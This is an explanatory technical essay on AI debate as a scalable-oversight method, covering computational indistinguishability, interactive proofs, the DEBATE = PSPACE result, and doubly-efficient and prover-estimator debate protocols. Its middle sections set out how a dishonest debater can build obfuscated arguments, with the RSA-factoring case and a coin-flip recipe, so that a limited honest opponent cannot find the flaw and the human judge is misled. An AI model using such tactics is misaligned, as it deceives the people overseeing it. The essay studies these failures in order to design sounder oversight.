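# Computational Indistinguishability and Information-Theoretic Guarantees in AI Debate and Scalable Oversight

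## What it means for a limited checker to be unable to tell two things apart

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that is too long or too complicated for a person to check. Training usually requires somebody to mark a model's output as good or bad, and for many tasks reliable marks are too expensive. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, only human judgment can settle what "right" means, and an expert must read the whole document to produce one training label. In AI debate, one proposed solution, two AI systems argue about whether the output is correct, and a person rules on the single narrow point where the argument ends.

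*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such an argument might run for a large software change. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value on a specific input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it. The second picks out a library call in the trace and says the library behaves differently. The first points to the documentation, and the second answers that the production environment runs another version. A person then settles the debate by looking up the version number.

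That person has learned almost nothing about the code. Any reason to trust the verdict has to come from the rules of the exchange, so researchers try to prove that an honest party following the rules wins and a dishonest party loses. Such a proof can give an information-theoretic guarantee, which holds against opponents with unlimited computation, or a weaker computational guarantee, which holds only against opponents whose computation stays under a stated limit. A computational guarantee leaves open the possibility of an error that someone with more computing power could detect. It relies on an idea from cryptography called computational indistinguishability.

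### Distance, tests and advantage

Take two sources, P and Q, each of which produces strings at random. The usual measure of how different they are is their statistical distance, which Haitner (2011), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines as

SD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all strings x, and P(x) is the probability that P produces x. The distance is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they have no string in common.

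Now suppose somebody receives one string and has to guess where it came from. A distinguisher is a test D that takes the string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between its average outputs on the two sources:

Adv(D) = | Pr[D(x) = 1 when x comes from P] − Pr[D(x) = 1 when x comes from Q] |.

A test that outputs 1 equally often on both sources has advantage 0, and its output gives no evidence about which source a sample came from. Haitner states that the largest advantage any algorithm can reach equals the statistical distance between the sources. The test that reaches it outputs 1 on exactly those strings that P produces more often than Q. Two sources at distance 0.001 can therefore be safely swapped when an observer sees only one sample, however powerful that observer is.

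Computational indistinguishability uses the same gap but a smaller set of tests. For a class F of tests and a small number δ, the sources P and Q are indistinguishable to F, up to δ, if every test in F has advantage below δ. The definition does not require P and Q to be close.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Let P pick one of the strings 000, 011, 101, 110 with equal probability, and let Q pick one of 001, 010, 100, 111. Every string from P has an even number of 1s and every string from Q an odd number. The two lists do not overlap, so the statistical distance is ½ × 8 × ¼ = 1, the maximum. Here is how some tests fare:

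| Test | Outputs 1 on P | Outputs 1 on Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The first two bits are equal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Most of the bits are 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The number of 1s is even | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros arise because, at any two positions, both sources show 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so a test that reads only two of the three bits has no advantage, however it processes them. In the same construction with 100 bits, no test that reads only 99 of them has any advantage. A test that reads every bit can separate the sources perfectly with a simple calculation. A claim that two sources are indistinguishable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of tests.

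The tests in the example can read only some of the bits. Cryptography mostly deals with tests that can read everything but have limited time. *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) describes the standard case, a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. A generator that stretches 128 random bits to 256 can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so its output is at distance at least 1 − 2^−128 from true randomness, close to the maximum of 1. An observer who could try every seed would almost always detect the difference, but the generator is supposed to hide it from observers who cannot try them all.

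Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard on average to invert. Goldreich notes that proving one-way functions exist is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. Neither the three-bit example nor the prover-estimator debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs to assume that they exist. The proof for prover-estimator debate uses a variant called outcome indistinguishability, constructing one of the two sources so that a given class of tests cannot distinguish it from the other.

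The two definitions also differ in how they limit the tests and the advantage. Goldreich's definition concerns a sequence of sources, one for each string length n. For every randomised test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n) and every polynomial p, the advantage must be below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead fix the class of tests and the number δ. This seems more useful for AI, since a trained model has one particular size, and a guarantee for large enough n might not cover it.

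A standard argument, which Goldreich calls the hybrid argument, bounds how much a test can gain from seeing many samples instead of one. Suppose a test separates m samples of P from m samples of Q with advantage ε. If we replace the samples from P with samples from Q one at a time, the test's average output changes by ε in total, so at least one replacement changes it by ε/m or more. That step yields a test for a single sample. An advantage of 0.1 over a thousand samples therefore implies an advantage of at least 0.0001 on one. The single-sample test has to fill in the other 999 samples, so the argument needs either sources that can be sampled efficiently or a stock of samples built into the test. In debate, one of the two sources is the set of true answers to hard questions, which nobody can sample efficiently.

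### From secret messages to proofs

The idea began with encryption. Claude Shannon's notion of perfect secrecy required that an intercepted message reveal nothing to an eavesdropper, whatever the eavesdropper computes. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, considered only eavesdroppers with polynomially bounded resources. Their "line-tapper" is a small circuit that receives an encrypted message and outputs one bit. It distinguishes two messages if its chance of outputting 1 differs between them by more than 1/P(k), where P is a polynomial and k measures the strength of the system. They describe their scheme's security as a "polynomially bounded version" of Shannon's definition. Yao (1982), in *Theory and application of trapdoor functions*, worked on the same idea more generally, as a theory of the information that a feasible computation can extract. Goldreich credits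 the notion to Goldwasser, Micali and Yao.

Meanwhile the idea of a proof was loosening. In 1985 Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, proposed proofs in which the reader asks questions and accepts a very small chance of being wrong. In such an interactive proof a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that some statement is true. Chen and colleagues give the two conditions in their modern form:

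- Completeness: if the statement is true, there is an honest prover strategy that makes the verifier accept.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, where the probability comes from the verifier's own random choices.

A protocol that Goldreich takes from later work with Micali and Avi Wigderson makes both concrete. The prover claims that the points of a certain network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover shuffles the names of the colours, puts each point's colour in its own locked box and hands over the boxes. The verifier picks a line at random, the prover opens the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier rejects if the colours match. An honest prover with a valid colouring always passes. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line would make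 the verifier reject, whatever the boxes contain. In a network of 100 lines, the verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/100. Over 500 rounds with fresh shuffles, a cheating prover passes every round with probability at most 0.99^500, which is under 0.7 per cent.

The kind of soundness depends on the boxes. In practice, each box is a commitment, a string that fixes a value without revealing it. One commitment scheme that Goldreich describes uses a one-to-one function that is hard to invert, and in that scheme a box can open to only one value. No amount of computation lets the prover change the contents, so the soundness is information-theoretic, which is called statistical soundness. But a verifier with unlimited computation could work out what is in a box before the prover opens it.

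Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988), in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, also built boxes with the opposite weakness. No amount of computing power lets anyone see into them, but a prover who factored a large enough number while the protocol was running could open a box to show either value. If the colouring game uses these boxes, its steps stay the same but its guarantee drops to computational soundness. Strategies for proving false statements still exist, and the verifier relies on the assumption that no prover with feasible computing power can find one.

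Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, called the weaker kind of protocol an argument, rather than a proof, because the verifier's confidence must rest on an assumption. They also pointed out that a cheating prover has to break the assumption before the protocol ends, so a method that needs months on a supercomputer is no use to it. A curious verifier facing the first kind of box can record the exchange and spend those months breaking the assumption afterwards. A computational guarantee therefore limits what someone can do by a certain time, and that deadline is part of the guarantee.

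### Human judgment as a black box

All of this assumes a statement with a mathematical definition, such as "this network has a good colouring". There is no mathematical definition of a fair contract clause, and the only way to find out whether a clause is fair is to ask somebody.

Complexity theorists represent this with an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a task as a set of instructions with access to an oracle. The instructions correspond to a plan written in ordinary language, and each query, answered in a single step, corresponds to putting one question to human judgment. Chen and colleagues also allow the oracle to be a large database such as the web. Many classical results on interactive proofs need the full mathematical description of the computation, which a black box does not provide. These results therefore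 do not relativise, meaning that they fail once everyone has access to an arbitrary oracle.

The device also carries an assumption, that the box gives the right answer. Real people get tired and make the same mistakes repeatedly.

The main tool here for measuring computation is the circuit, a fixed network of simple operations (AND, OR and NOT), called gates, that turns input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Testing whether three bits contain an even number of 1s, as in the last row of the table above, takes about nine gates. An oracle circuit has an extra kind of gate that sends a question to the oracle. A debater can take the oracle's place. In a circuit with queries to A, some gates call A's strategy, and each call counts as one gate however much computation A does to answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to express that one debater needs only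 slightly more computation than the other, without specifying how much either has.

### Every question, or most of them

The soundness condition for interactive proofs is a worst-case guarantee. It covers every false statement, with probability taken only over the verifier's random choices, so the guarantee holds even if a cheating prover picks the false statement that suits it best. An average-case guarantee fixes a distribution of questions and applies only to the average over that distribution.

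An average error of at most 1 per cent could mean a small error on every question or total failure on one question in a hundred, and an opponent who can influence the choice of question will pick one that fails. Goldwasser and Micali gave an example from encryption. Michael Rabin's scheme turns a message m into m² modulo a large number n, and Rabin had proved that anyone who can reverse this for even a modest fraction of all squares (one in log n) can factor n. But meaningful messages may be a vanishingly small share of the numbers below n. Consistent with Rabin's theorem, someone could have a method that decodes all of those messages and almost nothing else, and still be unable to factor n.

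Prover-estimator debate has an average-case soundness guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the rewards push the debaters towards correct answers on average over the training questions, but not that the judge can tell who is right on every question. They believe that some weakening of the worst-case guarantee is necessary, and they leave a formal proof of this as an open problem.

### Who is limited

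Papers in this field use "efficient" and "bounded" of three different parties, and the consequences differ completely.

The human judge can answer only a few questions. This is the reason for having a protocol in the first place.

A theorem that assumes the dishonest side has limited computation is weaker, because it covers fewer attacks. A protocol with this weaker guarantee is called an argument rather than a proof.

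The honest side may have limited computation as well. Requiring it to succeed anyway makes a theorem stronger, and a guarantee that depends on an honest party with infinite resources is of little use to people who train models. Goldreich warns against confusing this limit with a limit on the cheating side, which is easy to do with terms like "doubly-efficient". As Chen and colleagues use the term, a doubly-efficient interactive proof has a very fast verifier and an honest prover that runs in polynomial time, but the cheating prover still has unlimited computation.

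Debate adds a complication because either of the two debaters might be the honest one. A verifier facing a single prover catches false claims alone, but in a debate the honest debater has to catch them. Soundness therefore also depends on the honest debater's computing power, because a false claim can survive if refuting it takes more work than that debater can do.

| Setting | Judge or verifier | Honest side | Dishonest side |
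|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Polynomial time | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Argument | Polynomial time | Efficient in practical schemes | Polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient interactive proof with an oracle | Near-linear time, few questions to the oracle | Polynomial time | Unlimited |
| Prover-estimator debate | One question to the human, in the last round | Prover: a strategy from a fixed class. Estimator: somewhat more than the prover it faces | Prover: a strategy from the same class. Estimator: unlimited |

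The last row, prover-estimator debate, is unusual. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then looks for a subclaim where Bob's probability is wrong and bets on the direction of the error. Bob may have no idea which subclaims are true, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with not much more computation than Alice has, he can always find probabilities that she cannot tell from the truth on average over the questions.

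Alice, the prover, is the distinguisher here: she tries to tell the correct answers apart from answers drawn at random according to Bob's probabilities. The human judge takes no part in that comparison, so "computationally indistinguishable from the truth" means that Alice cannot detect the error, not that the human could be fooled. Her inability is useful because she is the one who would benefit from detecting it. Suppose Alice has written code that fails in a way neither she nor Bob can locate. Bob gives low probabilities to her claims that the various parts work. To win, she would have to show that some particular probability is unreasonably low, and she cannot reliably find one.

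How good Bob's probabilities must be therefore depends on Alice's ability. Probabilities that are good enough against one prover may have flaws that a more capable prover can find, in which case Bob has to improve as well. Indistinguishability does not protect against wrong oracle answers from the human judge in the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems they would like later protocols to address.

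## Debate between unlimited debaters, and why it fails for limited ones

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

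"AI Safety via Debate" uses the running example of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The possible objections and replies form a tree far too large for anyone to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters made their best moves, just as a game of Go is evidence about its opening move only if strong players played it.

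The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question for any real setting, and their proofs apply only to an idealised one.

### What unlimited debaters can settle

Replace the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and give the debaters as much computation as they like. The range of questions that H can settle then depends on the length of the debate:

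| Statements before H decides | Condition for a "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice makes one | Some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice makes one, Bob replies | Some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, in turn | "Some" and "every" alternate to the end | PSPACE |

P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and NP contains those where it can check a "yes" in polynomial time given the right hint. PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger, contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues give perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, as one example of a PSPACE problem.

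Their theorem is that for every question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play produces the right answer. The proof goes through quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula puts "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each true-or-false variable, as in

∀y ∃z : y ≠ z.

We can read the formula as a game. Alice chooses values for the ∃ variables and tries to make the final statement true, while Bob chooses values for the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. They choose in the order written. In the formula above, Bob goes first, Alice wins by choosing the opposite value, and the formula is true. If we swap the order to ∃z ∀y : y ≠ z, Bob wins by copying Alice's choice, and the formula is false. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, because that is what the quantifiers mean. The judge only has to put the chosen values into the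 final statement and evaluate it.

The remaining step is to turn an arbitrary PSPACE question into a formula of polynomial length. A program that uses s bits of memory has at most 2^s memory states, so if it ever answers "yes", it does so within 2^s steps. Alice claims that it gets from its starting state a to a "yes" state b in that time. She names the state m that she says it reaches halfway, and Bob picks one half, a to m or m to b, for her to defend. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after s rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real midpoint, which makes both halves true, and she wins whatever Bob picks. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob can pick that half. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10^30 steps, but the debate about it takes only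 100 rounds.

Conversely, a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins any debate of polynomial length by trying the possible exchanges one at a time and storing only the current one, with a few notes. So debate settles exactly the PSPACE questions, a result written as DEBATE = PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues also give a more concrete debate, about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between 0–7 and 8–15, and says 4 and 3. The 3 should be a 2, so Bob picks 8–15. She splits her 3 into 1 for 8–11 and 2 for 12–15, and Bob picks 12–15, where the only prime is 13. She says there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob picks 14–15. Alice now has to name the prime and says 15. The judge tests 15 and finds it isn't prime, so Alice loses. The judge only had to add small numbers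 and test one for primality, while Bob had the hard job of knowing in every round which of Alice's counts was wrong.

### What the theorem takes for granted

This guarantee is information-theoretic and holds in the worst case, so on every question the debater with the true answer can beat every possible opponent. But the proof relies on the honest debater having unlimited computation too. To name the true midpoint of a run of 10^30 steps, an honest Alice generally has to run the program. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identify the original framework's main limitation as its assumption that the honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps.

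Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also say that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Equal strength is easy to arrange by using the same network for both. They hope that debaters who play well but not perfectly would still try to be honest, but describe this hope as "far from a solid argument".

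Their one experiment stays close to the ideal. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, each committed to a label, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The agents chose pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when shown six random pixels. When the six pixels came from a debate, the honest agent won on 88.9 per cent of images. That is a large gain, but both agents could see the whole digit, one was honest by design, and neither had to find a flaw that was hard to find.

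People still disagree about how far theorems about perfect players apply to real ones. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* classifies several training schemes by the problems they solve at the optimum, and notes that a person who knew the model was optimal could trust its answer without being able to verify it. A commenter there objected that no physical machine solves problems outside P, so none can play these optimal strategies, and a safety argument about optimal play does not cover anything we could build. Another replied that it is still useful to know where training would end up if it went perfectly, as with convergence proofs in reinforcement learning. That seems a fair reason to prefer one scheme to another, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular trained model. More recently, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude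 from the PSPACE result that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that a theory of oversight has to start from what models can learn.

### Why there are two debaters

Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. This means a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question, so a second debater to point out lies seems unnecessary.

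The trouble comes from how the proof turns the formula into arithmetic modulo a large prime, where "x and y" becomes xy and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also work for other numbers, so "x and y" is 15 when x = 3 and y = 5. The prover sends polynomials that supposedly summarise the formula over the remaining variables, and the verifier tests each one at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 10 numbers, so if the prime is around a million, a false polynomial passes the test with probability at most about 1 in 100,000.

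This proof fails when the formula contains a query to an oracle, the black box that stands for human judgment. To finish the check, the verifier needs the oracle's answers at inputs like 3 and 5, but the oracle only has answers for strings of 0s and 1s. Similarly, a lawyer can say whether a contract clause is fair, but an input containing a 3 doesn't correspond to any clause. A different proof would not solve the problem in general, because relative to a random oracle, with probability one, single-prover proofs cannot handle every problem in PSPACE.

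The debate proof relativises without change. The players choose actual bits, the judge substitutes them into the final statement, and if that statement contains an oracle query, the judge makes the query. In the halving game, the last disputed step may be a judgment that a human has to make.

Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Irving and Marshall call it only a heuristic and have not precisely defined a non-relativising result. They would welcome an application that broke the rule, since non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The rule is meant for the messy case where the verifier is something like a human. A result that relativises may still not be useful, because an oracle that everyone can query models human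 intuition and its limits, but not the limits of what the machines can work out.

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They show that one prover can be enough, even with an oracle, when a few wrong oracle answers would not change the result.

### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a very long transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little reading is enough. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f as the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript combined, that a judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The definition allows transcripts of any length.

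If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read, and these must include all n input bits. Letting the judge use randomness and err a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

The upper bound comes from cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with S gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ S bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, for log₂ S + 3 bits in total. For a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate.

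The same method works for the judge's computation. In the 2018 debate, this is a circuit of polynomial size, so Alice can write it out as well and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE with a number of queries proportional to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the problems decidable with logarithmically many queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra advice for each input length. They estimate around 20 queries for a million-bit input, but this is a minimum. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, their bound is still only about 43.

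These results assume unlimited debaters, as the 2018 work did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read only logarithmically many bits if the debaters were limited. In the plain circuit debate, Bob's task is manageable because he can recompute the S gates and compare the results. In a debate about a general PSPACE problem, the few bits the judge reads are useful only if Bob objected in the right places earlier, and the theorem doesn't limit how much computation he needs to find them.

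### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described a kind of argument that defeats a limited Bob. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, and split the range of possible factors at a single point. The version with many intervals appears in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* and in the prover-estimator paper of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It goes like this:

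1. Somebody multiplies two large random primes, keeps them secret and publishes the product N. The question for debate is whether N is prime.
2. Both debaters can quickly find out that it is not. If an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation never mentions 7 or 13. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable relative of this check and works on numbers with thousands of digits.
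3. Alice claims that N is prime all the same. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into q intervals and says that none of them contains a factor.
4. Bob knows that she is wrong somewhere. At most two of the intervals contain a factor, and to say which ones he would have to make progress on factoring N, for which there is no known polynomial-time method. Alice doesn't know either.
5. Bob picks an interval anyway, Alice divides it into smaller ones with the same claim about each, and so on down to a single number. The judge checks whether that number divides N.

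Bob loses unless he is extremely lucky. Once he picks an interval without a factor, everything Alice says is true, so a judge who makes no mistakes awards her the debate even though she lied earlier. If Bob guesses among primes of the right size for RSA-2048, his chance of finding a factor is below one in 10^300.

This debate has the same structure as the one about counting primes, and the same step of the argument fails. In the 2018 proof, if Alice's claim is false, then one of its parts is false and Bob can point to it. One of the parts is false here too, and an unlimited Bob would win by factoring N and naming the interval, so the theorem still holds. But the proof relies on Bob being able to make any winning move that exists, which is guaranteed only when computation is unlimited. Giving the debaters equal strength does not help, because Alice can lie without knowing more than Bob does,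 and refuting the lie is much harder than telling it.

Bob can show the judge the result of the primality test, along with a proof that the test is correct. But Alice can then say about his proof what he says about hers, that it must contain a mistake she can't locate. Every step of Bob's proof that the judge checks is correct, but so is almost every step of Alice's. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular case would defeat debate in practice, since Bob could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in a primality proof are much easier to find than factors of N. They offer it as a simple example of a problem that is harder to spot elsewhere.

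*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another reply. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If she claims that this number has no factors either, he reveals them. This works in general only if Bob can make problems that he secretly knows the answer to and that Alice cannot tell from the real ones. For some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, nobody can do that efficiently. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know", and it would then take a further argument to show that the two problems are equally hard. In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives each interval a small probability of containing a factor, and Alice has to show where he is wrong.

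### Obfuscated arguments between people

If all this depended on secret primes, it would be a curiosity. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that needs no number theory. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false, and otherwise A is. Neither debater knows which. Alice defends each line in the same way with a new coin-flip statement, which gives four lines with one false, then eight, and so on. After 20 rounds there are about a million lines, each with about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. The argument is certainly wrong, but Bob cannot honestly object to any particular line.

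They discovered the obfuscation problem through experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. In early rounds, debaters used dishonest tactics such as evasive answers, ambiguous wording and true statements with misleading implications. They changed the rules to deal with each of these tactics, but found no fix for obfuscation. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, including ones about melting icebergs and a ball on a string, and the flaw seemed impossible to find without checking every node of the tree.

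Honest arguments do not necessarily look different from dishonest ones, for instance by being shorter. In the published examples, the honest arguments ran to about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. At the end points, the debaters sometimes disagreed only about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96 per cent likely. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

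This is evidence that people can construct such arguments, but it does not measure how often they win. Barnes said that they had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. In free-form debates, it was also less clear that these arguments helped the dishonest side, because it had many other ways to cause confusion. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others had already pointed out that optimal play might be computationally out of reach. The new finding was how readily the problem came up in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the prover-estimator paper, conclude that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards obfuscation without anyone designing it. Theorists have treated it as a central problem ever since, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes it as the major obstacle for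 earlier work on provably correct debate.

Limiting the debaters' computation severely weakens the 2018 theorem. Suppose an answer rests on 1,000 steps that an AI can follow but a human cannot, and each of these unpacks into 1,000 steps that a human could judge. If Bob can say which AI step is wrong, the debaters need to write out only about 2,000 steps. If he can't, he has to unpack them all, which again takes a million steps. Barnes and Christiano state the general limit in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions where a prover can write a complete proof of polynomial length and a verifier can check it in polynomial time using random choices. An honest debater with limited computation can still defend a conclusion if the whole human-readable argument for it is short enough to write out.

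## Doubly-efficient debate and the cost of writing out the whole argument

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, a family of protocols built around arguments that are short enough to write out. The honest debater and the judge must both be efficient, but the dishonest debater may use unlimited computation.

The claim under debate has the form "program M outputs 1 on input x", where M is a set of instructions that may include questions to the human-judgment oracle. Alice argues for the claim and Bob against it. The protocol gives each an honest strategy with a time limit. Completeness now requires Alice's honest strategy to win more than half the time when the claim is true, and soundness requires the same of Bob's when it is false. Both conditions hold for every input and against opponents with unlimited computation, so the guarantee is information-theoretic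 and worst-case, like the one from 2018, but here the honest debater can carry out its strategy.

When a debater consults the oracle, it predicts what a person would say, based on what it learned in training, whereas a real person answers the judge's questions. Only the judge's questions therefore take human time. Nothing in the model forces a debater to report its predictions truthfully.

### Write it out, point to a step, check it

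Suppose M takes T steps and human answers are fixed, so that the same question always gets the same answer. The protocol is very short:

1. Alice writes out the transcript of M running on x: the bit that M writes at each step, including a predicted answer for every question to the oracle. The last bit is the output, which she says is 1.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier bits that this step depends on.
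3. The judge reads only those bits and checks the step. If the step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is right and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the claim is true, Alice can write the real transcript, and Bob has no error to point to. If M really outputs 0, Alice's transcript still ends in 1, so it must differ from the real one somewhere. Bob runs M, compares the two transcripts and points to the first step where they differ. Everything before that step is correct, so the step does not follow from the bits it depends on, and the judge can see that it doesn't.

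Each debater runs M once, which takes time proportional to T log T, where the logarithm comes from keeping track of positions in M's memory. The judge asks at most one human question, however long the computation is. The theorem requires only one honest debater able to run M, not the equally able debaters that Chen and colleagues object to.

Cross-examination keeps the judge's work this small, as in the debate about a circuit. The 2023 version also lets all parties question separate copies of a debater, and these copies cannot communicate with each other. This is easy to arrange with language models, since deleting the earlier messages from a model's context gives a fresh copy.

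Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving game from 2018. T is now small enough for both sides to compute the true midpoint. The judge has to read roughly log T snapshots of M's memory, which is a lot to read if M uses much memory.

### When people give different answers

People disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The main theorem therefore treats each human answer as random, as if every question went to a randomly chosen rater.

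The debaters then have to predict probabilities, and over T steps, errors of size 1/T in each probability can change the chance of the final output by a constant amount. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability in the oracle changes by at most ε, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by at most Kε.

Their example compares two statistics about a population. Suppose 1,000 people each have a fixed yes-or-no answer, and each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being recorded wrongly. The expected share of yes answers changes by at most 0.001, but the parity of the yes count (whether it is odd or even) is wrong about 43 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is almost not worth asking human judges a question this sensitive to error, which seems right. Still, any T-step program satisfies the condition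 for some K proportional to T, so the condition is useful only when K is small.

The protocol builds the transcript one bit at a time. In each round:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two and drop the whole-number part. The result is uniformly random if either number is, so a cheat on one side cannot steer it.
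3. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate and say that Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob never objects, the last bit decides the debate. If he objects, the judge collects many independent answers to the disputed question and compares the fraction of yes answers with Alice's number. Bob wins if the two differ by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up.

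Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on caffeine and learning and has been told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and says that three in four people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so the judge asks raters whether they see one. With K = 1 the tolerance is 1/600, so Alice wins if between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of them say yes.

The main step in the proof deals with the case where Alice's probabilities are slightly wrong but Bob doesn't challenge them. The debate then runs M correctly, but with an oracle whose probabilities are all within 1/d of the true ones. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the chance that M outputs 1 by at most K/d, which is no more than 1/150. After some further small losses from sampling, the honest side wins the debate with probability at least 3/5 if M gives the right answer with probability above 2/3.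 Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates reduces the chance of error to at most about 2 per cent.

The number of human answers is proportional to K² and constant in T, but the constant is huge. The judge takes 192 · d² · log 100 samples, which for K = 1 comes to about 20 million answers to a single question. Part of this comes from generous bounds, but even a standard poll needs roughly 350,000 answers to estimate a probability near one half to within 1/600 with 95 per cent confidence. A judge who ran M directly, with real people answering, would ask at most T questions. So with the printed constants, the protocol saves human effort in a disputed debate only when the computation has more than 20 million steps. The theorem is better used to understand how the number of human answers grows than to estimate how many a debate would need.

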